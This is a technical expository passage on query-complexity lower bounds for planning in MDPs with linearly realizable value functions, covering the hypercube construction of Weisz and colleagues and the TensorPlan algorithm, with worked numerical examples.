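The Bellman optimality equations have a unique solution, so q equals q* if it satisfies them. Most cases hold by definition. Game-over states and repeated actions have zero value and zero features. The action a* receives its predicted value as an immediate reward and leads to a state with value zero. At the last stage, the expected reward equals the predicted value.

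This leaves a new action a other than a*, taken before the last stage. Its reward is zero, so q(s, a) must equal the largest predicted value in the next state sa. In that state, a* has the value

ε · 2^(H−h−1) · (0.6 + σ(sa, a*))

= ε · 2^(H−h−1) · (1.2 + 2 · σ(s, a) · ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩)

= ε · 2^(H−h) · (0.6 + σ(s, a) · ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩),

which is exactly q(s, a). It remains to check that no other action in sa has a higher value. For a*, the bracket 0.6 + σ(sa, a*) is at least 0.8, because σ is at least 0.2. For another new action a′, the bracket 0.6 + σ(sa, a′) · ⟨v_a′, v_a*⟩ is at most 0.8, because σ is at most 1 and the inner product is at most 0.2. Repeated actions are worth zero. So a* is optimal in every reachable state of the tree, and q* is exactly linear.

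For example, let ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩ = 0.1 for some action a at the start. Its predicted value is 0.7 · ε · 2^(H−1). After the agent takes a, σ(a, a*) = 0.6 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.8, and the value of a* in the new state is (0.6 + 0.8) · ε · 2^(H−2), which is again 0.7 · ε · 2^(H−1).

### What the scaling and the offset do

The Bellman check uses only σ(sa, a*), the scaling of the secret action. If the rule for σ applied to this action alone, the planner could identify a* from the feature table. The construction therefore computes σ(sa, a′) for each action a′ as if a′ were the secret one. This makes the feature table the same for all k MDPs, so the planner cannot use it to distinguish them. The predicted values of the other actions only need to be no higher than that of a*, which the bounds on σ guarantee.

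This rule is also why the construction must exclude repeated actions. If a′ were equal to a, the inner product in the rule would be 1, and σ could jump from 1 to 2.6. Further repetitions would make σ grow exponentially and cancel the decline in values towards the last stage. The secret action a* must end the game because, if the game continued, taking a* again would be a worthless repeat, and some other action would be optimal from then on.

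Without the offset, a wrong action's predicted value would be proportional to σ(s, a) · ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩, which is negative for some actions. Rewards are never negative, so values cannot be either, and the offset makes them all positive. The offset also produces the constant 0.6 in the rule for σ, because it is twice as large in s as in sa and the value of a* in sa has to make up the difference. This constant keeps σ above 0.2, so a* remains the best action.

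The factor of 2 per stage follows from the inner-product bound of 1/5. For a general bound γ, σ has to stay between γ and 1, so its range has width 1 − γ. If values grow by a factor g per stage towards the start, one step of the rule can move σ by up to gγ in either direction. The largest g that fits is therefore

g = (1 − γ)/(2γ).

This is 1.5 for γ = 1/4, the bound that RL Theory uses, 2 for γ = 1/5 and 4 for γ = 1/9. At γ = 1/3 there is no growth, and the construction fails. A smaller γ gives faster growth but requires more dimensions for the same number of actions. For example, guaranteeing e^20 vectors with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound takes 2,560 dimensions for γ = 1/4, 4,000 for γ = 1/5 and 12,960 for γ = 1/9. The base 2 in the theorem is therefore not special, and only the exponential growth in H matters.

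### Why a planner with few queries cannot find a*

The proof compares each hard MDP with one that has no secret action. In this comparison MDP, the states and features are the same, every new action adds to the list, and all rewards are zero.

Suppose a planner runs from the start state of the comparison MDP, and consider its first n queries. Each query tries one action, and the planner may also return one, so at most n + 1 different actions occur. The probabilities of occurring therefore sum to at most n + 1 over all k actions, so some action occurs with probability at most (n + 1)/k. Let a* be such an action.

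Now the same planner runs in the hard MDP with this a*. As long as it does not query a* and all last-stage rewards come out as 0, every answer is the same as in the comparison MDP. A last-stage query of a wrong action returns 0 with probability at least 1 − ε, so n of them all return 0 with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Therefore, with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n · (1 − (n + 1)/k),

the planner either returns a wrong action or needs more than n queries.

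A sound planner can return a wrong action only rarely. If every wrong action at the start has a gap of at least Δ, then a δ-sound planner returns one with probability at most δ/Δ. The remaining probability belongs to runs with more than n queries, so the expected number of queries is at least

n · [(1 − ε)^n · (1 − (n + 1)/k) − δ/Δ].

The bracket stays above a positive constant as long as n is a small enough fraction of both k and 1/ε. Since k is e^Ω(d) and 1/ε is of order 2^H, this gives the minimum in the theorem. The bound holds even if the planner has unlimited computing time and chooses its queries adaptively and at random.

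This argument depends on noisy rewards. If a last-stage query returned the expected reward, d − 1 well-chosen queries would reveal v_a*, however small ε is. With noise, a query must be repeated about 1/ε times to estimate the mean, because almost all the rewards are zero. According to RL Theory, random transitions with deterministic rewards can replace the noisy rewards.

### A numerical example

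Let d − 1 = 4,000 and H = 25. The number of actions is then e^20, or about 485 million, and the tree has more than 10^208 states. Let ε = 2 × 10^(−8). At the start, 2^24 · ε is about 0.336, so a* is worth 0.54 and every other action is worth between 0.13 and 0.27. The action gap there is therefore at least 0.268.

The construction does not rely on large features or weights. Dividing all the feature vectors by the length of the longest and multiplying the weights by the same number leaves predictions unchanged and gives a weight vector of length 0.55. A policy that never takes a* earns at most 1.6 × 10^(−8) per episode on average, and querying a wrong action at the last stage returns a reward with probability at most about 1 in 60 million. The action gap and the values both shrink towards the last stage, although a later variant of the construction for online learning keeps the gap constant.

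For n = 25 million queries, (1 − ε)^n is about 0.61 and (n + 1)/k is about 0.05, so the product in the proof is about 0.575. A 9/128-sound planner may return a wrong action with probability at most 0.0703/0.268, or about 0.262. It therefore makes more than 25 million queries with probability at least 0.31, so the expected number of queries for a single decision is at least 7.8 million.

The same calculation shows when each term of the minimum matters. If we change the horizon and adjust ε to keep the gap at the start the same, the bound is about 8,400 queries for H = 15 and 66 million for H = 35. Increasing the horizon beyond 35 hardly raises the bound, because trying the actions at the start in random order finds a* after about 243 million queries on average. A single query identifies a*, since it gives an immediate reward of 0.54 and all other actions give none.

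For this family, then, once H is large compared with d, increasing H further does not make planning harder. The bound for least-squares value iteration keeps growing, with an exponent of order H log d. When H is much smaller than d, this exponent exceeds that of the lower bound only by a logarithmic factor, but for a fixed d the gap grows without limit as H increases. RL Theory conjectures that a better planner exists for a fixed d and a long horizon, and lists finding one as an open problem. Such a planner could matter in practice, since many applications have thousands of steps or more but may not need many features.

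### Discounted rewards

The construction also works with a discount factor α below 1. The Bellman equation for a wrong action becomes q*(s, a) = α · v*(sa). The rule for σ and the constant 0.6 can stay the same if the factor 2^(H−h) in the features becomes (2α)^(H−h), where H is now the depth of the tree. For a general inner-product bound γ, values then grow by a factor of α(1 − γ)/(2γ) per stage.

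With α = 2/3, there is no growth when γ = 1/4, but the growth factor is 4/3 when γ = 1/5. The tree then needs 59 stages instead of 25 to give the same ε and at least the same gap at the start. Because a discounted process has no fixed end, the tree can be as deep as necessary, and 1/ε can exceed the number of actions. The discounted bound of Weisz and colleagues therefore has only the term e^Ω(d).

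With α = 2/3, the effective horizon 1/(1 − α) is only 3, so these MDPs are hard even with strong discounting. This is consistent with the known guarantee for sparse sampling. For a fixed discount factor and accuracy, sparse sampling has a running time that is a power of the number of actions, which here is exponential in d.

### Is the large number of actions to blame?

The theorem shows that planning with e^Ω(d) actions can be hard even when the actions' values are exactly linear in d features. Without any such relation between the actions, the hardness would be expected, because a planner would have to try them one by one.

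A single-stage problem shows how much this can help. Suppose a query at the start of the example returned q*(start, a) instead of the immediate reward. The planner would then face a linear bandit and could determine the values of all 485 million actions with at most 4,001 noiseless queries. Weisz and colleagues use this point in their 2022 paper on planning with few actions to conclude that the large action set cannot be the sole cause of the exponential hardness.

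The tree is hard because a query at the start returns zero for almost every action, and the information about the actions' values is in rewards 24 steps later that are almost never received. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Fundamental limits for linear function approximation*, likewise explains that nearly orthogonal vectors give a lower bound only when combined with a credit assignment problem, the problem of working out how much an early action contributes to later rewards.

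Having both several stages and many actions is not enough to make planning hard. Under q^π-realizability, where the action-values of every policy are linear, a polynomial number of queries suffices however many actions there are. Du and colleagues proved this for a fixed horizon. For discounted MDPs, Lattimore and colleagues gave a version of policy iteration in which the number of simulator calls does not depend on the number of states or actions. It follows the current policy in the simulator to estimate its values at a few well-chosen state-action pairs. It then extends these estimates to all other pairs by least squares and improves the policy.

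Later work extends such guarantees to algorithms without a simulator. *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* gives an online algorithm that needs polynomially many episodes and can handle infinitely many actions. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) is about learning from a fixed data set. In its analysis, a guarantee on the estimated weights covers all actions at once.

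The hard MDPs are far from satisfying q^π-realizability. Each of the k − 1 wrong actions a at the start leads to a different state. In each of these states, a policy can independently choose to take a*, which keeps the value of a at q*(start, a), or to repeat a, which reduces that value to zero. The resulting action-values at the start therefore span k − 1 dimensions, or about 485 million in the example, while 4,001 features can represent at most 4,001 dimensions. Only the optimal policy's values need to fit the features, and those of almost all other policies do not.

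Still, this construction needs a large action set. The reward for a* at the start is large and immediate, so with only ten actions a planner would find a* in ten queries, whatever the horizon. A hard example with few actions needs a different way to hide the good action.

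## A lower bound with only polynomially many actions

To be hard with few actions, an MDP has to spread the important choice over many steps and give no sign along the way of whether the agent is choosing well. In their 2022 paper, Weisz and colleagues constructed such MDPs. They proved that, for large enough d and H, every 0.01-sound planner has a query cost of at least

2^Ω(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)))

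on some of them, and that this already happens when the number of actions is min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)). The construction from 2020 needed e^Ω(d) actions.

The bound holds for MDPs with a linear v*, MDPs with a linear q*, and MDPs in which both functions are linear at all states reachable from the start. If both are linear at every state, reachable or not, polynomially many queries suffice. The bound holds under global access and with deterministic transitions. The feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most 315, however large d and H are. The bound also holds with more actions, because the extra ones can be copies of the others.

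A partial answer already existed for v*. RL Theory describes an undiscounted problem with no fixed horizon, based on shortest paths in a grid, in which a planner with about d actions must make on the order of 2^d/d queries per state. The rewards and transitions are deterministic. The 2022 theorem applies to a fixed horizon and also covers q*.

### A search game on a hypercube

Weisz and colleagues first describe a game without states or features, then turn it into an MDP. The secret is a corner w* of a p-dimensional hypercube, a list of p numbers, each 1 or −1. The corners replace the nearly orthogonal vectors of the earlier construction, because two random corners differ in about half of their coordinates, which makes their inner product small compared with p. Let diff(w, w′) be the number of coordinates in which corners w and w′ differ.

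The game starts at the corner w₀ = (1, …, 1), and w* differs from w₀ in at least p/4 and at most 3p/4 coordinates. The player picks up to K corners w₁, w₂, and so on, each of which must differ from the one before in at least p/4 coordinates. The game ends when a pick differs from w* in fewer than p/4 coordinates, or after K picks. It then pays 1 with probability

g(diff(w₀, w₁)) · … · g(diff(w_{k−1}, w_k)) · g(diff(w_k, w*)),

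where w_k is the last pick, and otherwise it pays 0. The penalty function is

g(x) = 1 − x/p + x(x − 1)/(2p²).

It decreases from 1 at x = 0 to slightly less than 1/2 at x = p. At x = p/4 it is just below 25/32, so each pick reduces the remaining value by at least 22 percent.

The player's best first pick is w*, which gives an expected payoff of g(diff(w₀, w*)). This is at least 11/32 for every allowed secret. A player who misses with all K picks has an expected payoff of at most (25/32)^(K+1).

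The minimum distance between picks is essential. Without it, the player could pick the same corner K times, and the final payoff would depend on that corner's distance to w* without an exponentially small factor. A moderate number of repetitions would then reveal the distance, and doing the same for other corners would reveal w*.

A planner for the game can query any allowed sequence of picks. It learns whether either of the last two picks is close to w*, meaning the pick differs from w* in fewer than p/4 coordinates, and it sees a random payoff if the game would end there. Eventually the planner commits to eight picks and receives the expected payoff at the first close one, or after the eighth if none is close. Later work uses similar games for other purposes. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Liu, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) proves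 lower bounds on computing time, and *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) changes the penalty to study how much expert advice a learner needs.

### Choosing a corner one coordinate at a time

The MDP has p actions, rather than one for each of the 2^p corners, and splits each pick of a corner into a round of p steps. Action a flips coordinate a of the current corner. The corner reached at the end of the round is the pick, and the next round starts there. With K rounds, the horizon is H = Kp.

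Two restrictions on repeated actions keep the agent's picks within the rules of the game. In the first ⌈p/4⌉ steps of a round, repeating an action ends the episode without a reward, so the agent has to flip at least p/4 different coordinates. After that, a repeated action fixes the corner for the rest of the round. The agent therefore cannot flip a coordinate back within a round, and it can stop flipping once it has moved far enough.

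A state is the list of actions taken so far, so the MDP is a tree, as in the earlier construction. The episode ends after the first round in which the agent picks a corner close to w*, or after the last round if it never does. The agent then receives the game's random payoff, and all earlier rewards are zero.

Suppose the agent is in the middle of a round. Let c be the product of the penalties from the completed rounds and m the number of coordinates it has flipped in this one. Let u be the number of coordinates that are still wrong and that the agent can still flip in this round, and e the number of wrong coordinates that it can no longer change until the next round. The best policy is greedy: flip the u wrong coordinates, then freeze the corner. The optimal value is

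v*(s) = c · g(m + u) · g(e).

The factor g(m + u) is the penalty for this round, since the agent will have flipped m + u coordinates by the end of it. The new corner differs from w* in e coordinates. If e is less than p/4, or if this is the last round, the game ends and g(e) is the last factor of the payoff. Otherwise the agent flips the remaining e coordinates in the next round, which brings it to w* and gives g(e) · g(0) = g(e). The formula is therefore the same whether the agent finishes in this round or the next.

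The formula also explains why the game ends at corners close to w*. If the game continued there, the next pick would have to differ in at least p/4 coordinates, so the agent could not move exactly to w*.

For example, let p = 8 and let w* differ from the start in 4 coordinates. The optimal value is g(4) = 0.594. If the agent first flips one of these 4 coordinates, then m = 1, u = 3 and e = 0, and the value is still g(4). If it first flips a coordinate that already matches w*, then m = 1, u = 4 and e = 1, and the value falls to g(5) · g(1) = 0.531 · 0.875 = 0.465.

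For larger p, a single mistake lowers the value much less. With p = 400 and a secret that differs from the start in 200 coordinates, one wrong flip reduces the value from 0.624 to 0.622, so a 0.01-sound planner can make a few such mistakes. But a planner that flips coordinates blindly gets about half of them wrong and almost never ends a round close to w*. In the MDPs with exponentially many actions, by contrast, the first choice alone determined most of the reward.

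### Why the penalty is quadratic

To reach w*, the agent has to flip every wrong coordinate at least once, and additional flips only reduce the payoff because g is decreasing. What remains is how to divide the flips between rounds. The greedy policy makes as many of them as possible in the current round. It is optimal because

g(x) · g(y) ≤ g(x + 1) · g(y − 1)

for all whole numbers x and y with 1 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ p − 1. Moving a flip from the round with fewer flips to the round with more therefore never reduces the payoff.

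The function g is the sum of the first three terms of the binomial series for (1 − 1/p)^x. If the penalty were the full exponential, the payoff would depend only on the total number of flips, and the greedy policy would also be optimal. But the value would contain products of up to p coordinates of w*, and representing it exactly in this way would take 2^p features.

The two-term penalty 1 − x/p would give a polynomial of lower degree, but the greedy policy would no longer be optimal. Covering p/2 in one round would give a factor of 0.5, while two rounds of p/4 would give 0.75² = 0.5625. With the quadratic penalty and large p, one round gives about 0.625 and two rounds give about 0.610. The quadratic term is therefore enough to make the greedy policy optimal, and it keeps the degree of the value low.

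### Values that are linear in p⁴ features

The agent's past actions determine c and m, but u and e depend linearly on the secret w*. Coordinate j of the current corner w contributes (1 − w_j w*_j)/2 to the number of wrong coordinates, which is 0 if w_j is right and 1 if it is wrong. Summing this over the coordinates that the agent can still flip gives u, and summing it over the others gives e.

Since g is quadratic, g(m + u) and g(e) are each polynomials of degree 2 in the coordinates of w*, so v* is a polynomial of degree 4. Such a polynomial is linear in the products of up to four coordinates. The weight vector θ* therefore lists all these products, and the features of a state are the coefficients that its actions determine. Allowing for every order of the coordinates, there are

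1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴

features. As in the earlier construction, they are the same for every secret.

The same features represent q*. Before the last step of a round, an action gives no reward and leads to a known next state, so its value is v* at that state. At the last step, the action completes the pick, and its value is a degree-2 polynomial in w*, so the same products can express it.

As before, a planner with global access can also query states that the agent can never reach, which here are those that follow a close pick. For the classes that require linearity everywhere, Weisz and colleagues let every action in such a state end the episode with exactly the reward that the features predict. A query there reveals that the secret is near, which is why the game's answers also report on the second-to-last pick. But to find such a state, the planner has to guess a close corner, which is as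 hard as finding one by ordinary search.

### How many queries the search takes

As in the earlier proof, we compare the real game with one in which every answer is zero. A planner that makes n queries and then commits to eight picks tests at most 2n + 8 corners. By a standard concentration inequality, at most a fraction e^(−p/8) of all corners is close to any given corner. Averaging over the possible secrets, there must be a w* that the planner comes close to with probability at most

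2(n + 5) · e^(−p/8).

In the real game with this secret, the planner could also learn something from a payoff. If a query misses w*, it can pay 1 only if it uses all K picks, and then with probability at most ε = (25/32)^(K+1). So n such queries all return zero with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Weisz and colleagues choose

n = min(e^(p/8)/16 − 5, (1/ε − 1)/7.5),

rounded down. The first term keeps the probability of coming close to w* below 1/8 in the comparison game. The second keeps the probability that all payoffs are zero above 7/8. With probability at least (7/8)², or about 0.77, the planner therefore comes close to the secret neither in its first n queries nor in its eight final picks, if it has made them by then.

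If it stops at that point, its expected payoff is at most (25/32)⁹, or about 0.11, while the optimum is at least 0.34. A planner that loses at most 0.01 on average can therefore stop there only rarely, so its expected number of queries must be greater than 0.05n. The number of final picks has to be small enough that the planner is unlikely to hit w* by luck, but large enough that missing with all of them greatly reduces the payoff, and eight satisfies both conditions.

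A planner for the MDP chooses one action at a time, so it runs up to 8p times during the first eight rounds. If each call makes N queries on average, these rounds take at most 8pN + 8p queries in the game, where the last term counts the agent's own steps. N must therefore be at least about 0.05n/(8p). Dividing by 8p noticeably lowers the bound in numerical examples, but the bound still grows exponentially.

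This also explains the two exponents in the theorem. The bound is exponential in the smaller of p and K. The features limit p to about d^(1/4). Since H = Kp, keeping p below √H ensures that K is at least about as large as p.

### At what size the bound matters

A lower bound smaller than d does not rule out a planner that makes only d queries. The following examples show how large the MDPs must be before the bound exceeds d.

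| | Smaller example | Larger example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions, p | 200 | 400 |
| Number of rounds, K | 90 | 200 |
| Horizon, H = Kp | 18,000 | 80,000 |
| Number of features, d | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Query bound for the game, n | about 8 × 10⁸ | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Resulting bound per call in the MDP | about 24,000 | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

In the smaller example, n is about half of d, and the bound for a planner in the MDP is much lower, so the theorem gives no useful bound in this case. Doubling p and slightly more than doubling K multiplies d by 16 and n by about 4 × 10¹¹. In the larger example, even the bound per call is about 200,000 times d.

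If K is large enough not to limit the bound, the bound per call first exceeds d at about p = 290, where there are 7 billion features. The number is this large partly because the feature list includes the same product in different orders, and products such as w*_j · w*_j that are always 1. Keeping each distinct product once reduces the number of features by a factor of about 24. The bound per call then exceeds d at about p = 260, with 190 million features.

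The constants in the proof are also loose. For example, the proof uses 11/32 as the lowest possible optimum, although the optimum is at least 0.53 for p = 400. Hardness may therefore begin at smaller sizes than those calculated here. Still, the difference from the case with exponentially many actions is large, since 4,001 features and 25 steps were enough there to force 7.8 million queries. The 2022 theorem shows that no planner can handle all these MDPs with polynomially many queries, but its bound becomes nontrivial only for very long feature vectors.

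### Why splitting actions into binary choices is not a general remedy

Polynomially many queries are enough to plan with two actions and a linear v*, so one could try numbering the actions in binary and letting the agent choose one bit at a time. Each original step then becomes about log₂(A) steps with two actions each. In the larger example, which has 400 actions, each step becomes nine, so the horizon grows from 80,000 to 720,000 steps.

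This conversion works when there are no features. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the new process is again an MDP if its states record the bits chosen so far, and that a near-optimal policy for it is also near-optimal in the original process. With four actions, for instance, the agent first chooses between two pairs and then picks an action from the chosen pair. Each original state becomes three states: one for choosing a pair and one for choosing within each pair. In general, the number of states grows by a factor of A − 1.

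The difficulty is that the new states also need features. When the agent has chosen only some of the bits, the optimal value is the maximum of q* over all actions still possible, and a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear. For example, if two actions remain, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the value is the larger of the two weights. A feature vector that gives the correct value of 1 for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 2 for (1, 1), but the correct value is still 1.

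Adding features can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose a planner could always do so with a number of new features polynomial in d and H, computed from the old features and what it learns during planning. It could then apply TensorPlan, which needs only polynomially many queries when the number of actions is fixed, to the two-action problem. The total number of queries would be polynomial in d, H and log₂(A), which contradicts the lower bound. Weisz and colleagues conclude that this approach cannot work in general once there are on the order of min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions.

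Splitting a large choice into smaller steps can work for particular MDPs. The hypercube construction, for example, splits a choice among 2^p corners into p steps, and its penalty is designed so that the maximum over all ways of completing a corner is a polynomial of degree 4.

The construction does not use just two actions, flipping or skipping each coordinate in a fixed order, because the agent could then skip wrong coordinates and have too few wrong ones left to meet the minimum of p/4 flips. Suppose w* differs from the current corner in exactly the first p/2 coordinates, and the agent has skipped them all. It now has to flip p/4 coordinates that are already right, which leaves 3p/4 wrong ones for the next round. The value is c · g(p/4) · g(3p/4), or about 0.42c, whereas the formula for v* would give c · g(0) · g(p/2), or about 0.62c. The value would therefore follow different formulas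 depending on how many wrong coordinates remain, and a polynomial of degree 4 could not represent it.

With p actions, this cannot happen. At least p/4 coordinates are wrong at the start of each round, and the agent can flip them in any order. No matter how many correct coordinates it flips first, it can still meet the minimum by flipping the wrong ones.

### Discounting and smaller action sets

The proof does not carry over directly to discounted rewards. The formula for v* relies on a payoff in the next round being worth as much as the same payoff in this round, but a discount factor γ would multiply the next round's payoff by γ^p. The optimal value would then depend on whether e is below p/4, and the single polynomial would no longer fit it. The bound for exponentially many actions does not have this limitation.

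The theorem also leaves open the case where the number of actions grows with d and H, but more slowly than min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)). The 2022 lower bound does not apply in this range. TensorPlan needs polynomially many queries when v* is linear and the number of actions is fixed, but its bound is no longer polynomial here because the number of actions appears in the exponent.

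## Planners that need few queries when actions are few or both value functions are linear

*On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) introduced TensorPlan, a planner that needs only polynomially many queries when v* is linear and the number of actions is fixed. It works with local access and handles random rewards and transitions. TensorPlan guesses one weight vector for the whole episode, checks the guess in the simulator, and uses every failed check to rule out other guesses. Least-squares value iteration instead fits each stage to estimates from the next.

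### The one-step error of a guess

A guess θ predicts the value ⟨φ(s), θ⟩ for each state s. The one-step error of the guess for action a in state s is

e(s, a; θ) = r(s, a) + E[⟨φ(S′), θ⟩] − ⟨φ(s), θ⟩,

where the features are zero once the episode is over. The planner can estimate this error by querying (s, a) many times and averaging the rewards and the features of the next states.

By the Bellman optimality equation, the largest error of the true weights θ* over all actions is zero in every state. Each state therefore has at least one action with zero error, and TensorPlan tests only this weaker condition.

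Suppose a guess θ has a zero-error action in every state the agent visits, and the agent always takes that action. The expected reward of each step then equals the predicted value of the current state minus the expected predicted value of the next one. Summing over the episode cancels every prediction except the first, so the expected total reward equals ⟨φ(s₀), θ⟩, where s₀ is the start state. If this prediction is at least v*(s₀), the agent has followed an optimal policy.

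### The steps of TensorPlan

The planner knows a bound B on the length of θ*. At the start of an episode, it repeats the following steps:

1. Among all weight vectors of length at most B that satisfy the stored constraints, choose the θ with the highest predicted value at s₀. At first there are no constraints.
2. Simulate episodes from s₀. In each state, estimate the one-step error of every action and take the action whose error is closest to zero.
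3. If every action in some state has a clearly nonzero error, store the constraint that some action must have zero error there, and go back to step 1.
4. If enough simulated episodes end without such a failure, keep θ for the real episode.

In the real episode, the planner again estimates the errors in each state and takes the action whose error is closest to zero. The true weights satisfy every constraint, so the planner never rules them out, and the θ it chooses always predicts a value of at least v*(s₀). Some states may still violate the condition, but the policy visits them too rarely to lose much reward.

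The two-step MDP from the first section shows how this works. The start state has features (1, 0.5), x has (1, 0), and y has (1, 1). The parameter vector is θ* = (0.4, 0.6). Let B = 1 and suppose the planner can measure errors exactly.

The highest prediction at the start is 1.12, for θ = (0.89, 0.45). Going right has zero error for every θ, because the features of the start state are the average of those of x and y. If the agent arrives in x, the prediction there is 0.89, but the two actions give 0.4 and 0.1. The planner stores the constraint

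(0.4 − θ₁)(0.1 − θ₁) = 0.

The best remaining guess is (0.4, 0.92), which predicts 0.86 at the start. It passes in x but fails in y, where it predicts 1.32 and the actions give 0 and 1. Requiring θ₁ + θ₂ to be 0 or 1 leaves four guesses, (0.4, 0.6), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, −0.4) and (0.1, −0.1), which predict 0.7, 0.55, 0.2 and 0.05 at the start. The planner chooses (0.4, 0.6), which is θ*.

The other three guesses are also correct value functions, but for policies that take the worse action in x, in y or in both. The test cannot exclude them, so TensorPlan relies on choosing the guess with the highest prediction. This means that even when v* is not linear, TensorPlan loses at most δ compared with the best deterministic policy whose value function is linear with weights of length at most B. Weisz and colleagues note that the test could instead require the best action to have zero error. The query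 bound would stay the same, but the guarantee would hold only if v* is linear.

### Turning "some action" into a linear condition

Each stored constraint allows A possibilities, one for each action, so it is not linear in θ. But at least one of several numbers is zero exactly when their product is zero. The condition for state s is therefore

e(s, 1; θ) · e(s, 2; θ) · … · e(s, A; θ) = 0.

Each factor is linear in the extended vector (1, θ), which has d + 1 entries:

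e(s, a; θ) = ⟨(r(s, a), E[φ(S′)] − φ(s)), (1, θ)⟩.

With one feature and two actions, the product has the form

(r₁ + x₁θ)(r₂ + x₂θ) = r₁r₂ + r₁x₂ · θ + x₁r₂ · θ + x₁x₂ · θ²,

which is linear in the list (1, θ, θ, θ²). In general, multiplying out the product gives ⟨T(s), M(θ)⟩. The vector M(θ) contains all products of A entries of (1, θ), and T(s) contains the coefficients, which depend only on the MDP. Both are tensor products with (d + 1)^A entries.

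This bounds the number of failures when there is no noise. Suppose θ satisfies all stored constraints but fails in a new state s. Then M(θ) is orthogonal to every stored vector but not to T(s), so T(s) cannot be a linear combination of the stored vectors. Each failure therefore adds a vector that is linearly independent of those already stored, so there can be at most (d + 1)^A failures. The bound does not depend on the horizon or the number of states.

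M(θ) contains many products more than once, in different orders. Counting each product once lowers the bound to the binomial coefficient of d + A over A. For d = 10, the two counts are:

| Number of actions, A | Entries of the tensor, 11^A | Distinct products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 66 |
| 5 | 161,051 | 3,003 |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 184,756 |

### Noise and the number of queries

With noise, the planner counts an error as nonzero if its estimate exceeds δ/(4H). It can miss smaller errors, but these add up over the H steps to at most a fraction of δ.

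After a failure, the planner measures the errors in that state again with more samples. The analysis guarantees only that each of the A errors is then larger than δ/(12H), so their product may be barely larger than (δ/(12H))^A. To store a useful constraint, the planner has to distinguish a number this small from zero, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. The number of actions therefore appears in the exponents of both H/δ and d.

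Weisz and colleagues also replace the count of independent vectors with the eluder dimension, because a new vector may be almost a combination of the old ones. The eluder dimension bounds how often a function can take a clearly nonzero value at a new point when its values at all earlier points were close to zero. Here the dimension is of order A · d^A, up to logarithmic factors.

The total number of queries per episode is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A and B. For two actions, the bound grows as d⁴H¹²/δ⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Each additional action raises the exponents of d and 1/δ by 2 and the exponent of H by 4.

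TensorPlan's query bound has large constants. With d = 10, H = 10, two actions, B = 1 and δ = 1, the sample sizes in the proof add up to about 10²⁶ queries. A sparse sampling tree with C = 100 ignores the features and has about 10²³ nodes for the same horizon. But the tree grows much faster with the horizon. At H = 20, it has about 10⁴⁶ nodes, while TensorPlan's bound is about 10²⁹ queries. The bound shows that the number of queries can be polynomial, but it is far too large to use directly.

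The simulator only has to return to the start state, move forward by one action, and sample each action repeatedly from the current state. For discounted rewards, the planner cuts the problem off at a fixed horizon, as sparse sampling does.

### Features that are only approximately right

TensorPlan tolerates a small misspecification η. To prove this, Weisz and colleagues construct a modified MDP that moves the features' error into the rewards. The value function in this MDP is exactly linear, and the simulator's rewards are slightly wrong, which the analysis already allows for.

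The allowed error is tiny because the planner must detect products of A small numbers. In the example with 10²⁶ queries, η can be at most about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Weisz and colleagues (2022) express the same limit as a loss. With polynomially many queries, this method achieves a loss of order η^(1/A), times a polynomial in H and d. Halving the loss therefore requires features 4 times as accurate with two actions, and about 1,000 times as accurate with ten.

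### Few queries but possibly a long computation

Step 1 needs no queries, but choosing the best remaining θ may take a long time. Each constraint restricts θ to a union of A hyperplanes, one for each action that could have zero error. With n constraints, a direct search has to consider up to A^n combinations of actions. For two actions and 60 constraints, that is about 10¹⁸, even though the planner can collect the constraints with polynomially many queries.

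Linear programming cannot replace this search, because the remaining set is not convex. In the two-step example, the set was four separate points. Constraints such as θ₁(1 − θ₁) = 0 force a weight to be 0 or 1, so systems of them can express hard combinatorial problems. Weisz and colleagues left open whether any planner runs in polynomial time. Later work proved, under assumptions from complexity theory, that none does.

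### A grid without a fixed horizon

TensorPlan's guarantee covers problems with a fixed horizon or discounting. For problems in which the agent incurs costs until it reaches a goal, Weisz and colleagues proved the lower bound mentioned earlier, which concerns shortest paths in a grid. Each point in the grid has m coordinates, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. The agent starts at the centre, and in each step it can change one coordinate by 1 or stay where it is. The goal s* is one of the 2^m corners, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. Each step has a cost of 1/m, except that staying at the goal has a cost of 0.

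The optimal value of a state is minus its distance to the goal, divided by m. A coordinate x of the state is at distance |x − x*| = 1 − x · x* from the corresponding coordinate x* of the goal, because x* is always −1 or 1. So

v*(s) = −1 + ⟨s, s*⟩/m,

which is linear in d = m + 1 features. There are 2m + 1 actions.

All costs are the same until the planner or the agent visits the goal, so the only way to find it is to try the corners. Suppose m = 30 and the planner makes a million queries per call. Each call encounters at most a million and one new states. For some goal, there is a probability of at least 1/2 that the first 2²⁹ different states encountered do not include it. In that case the agent takes at least 536 steps, which have a total cost of about 17.9, whereas the direct route from the centre costs 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 8. The same argument for general m gives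 the bound of order 2^d/d queries per call.

The grid also shows why many actions are a problem for TensorPlan's approach. Suppose a planner guesses that the goal is the corner s′. In every other state, a step towards s′ has zero error, so the guess fails only at s′. The resulting constraint rules out s′ but no other corner, so a planner that tests the corners one by one may need 2^m failures. The number of failures can therefore grow exponentially with A, at least when A grows with d.

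This result is consistent with TensorPlan's guarantee because the number of actions grows with d. The example also depends on having no fixed horizon. If the episode ended after H steps, all states too far from the goal to reach it in time would have the same cost, and v* would no longer be linear. For this reason, the 2022 lower bound for polynomially many actions needed a different construction.

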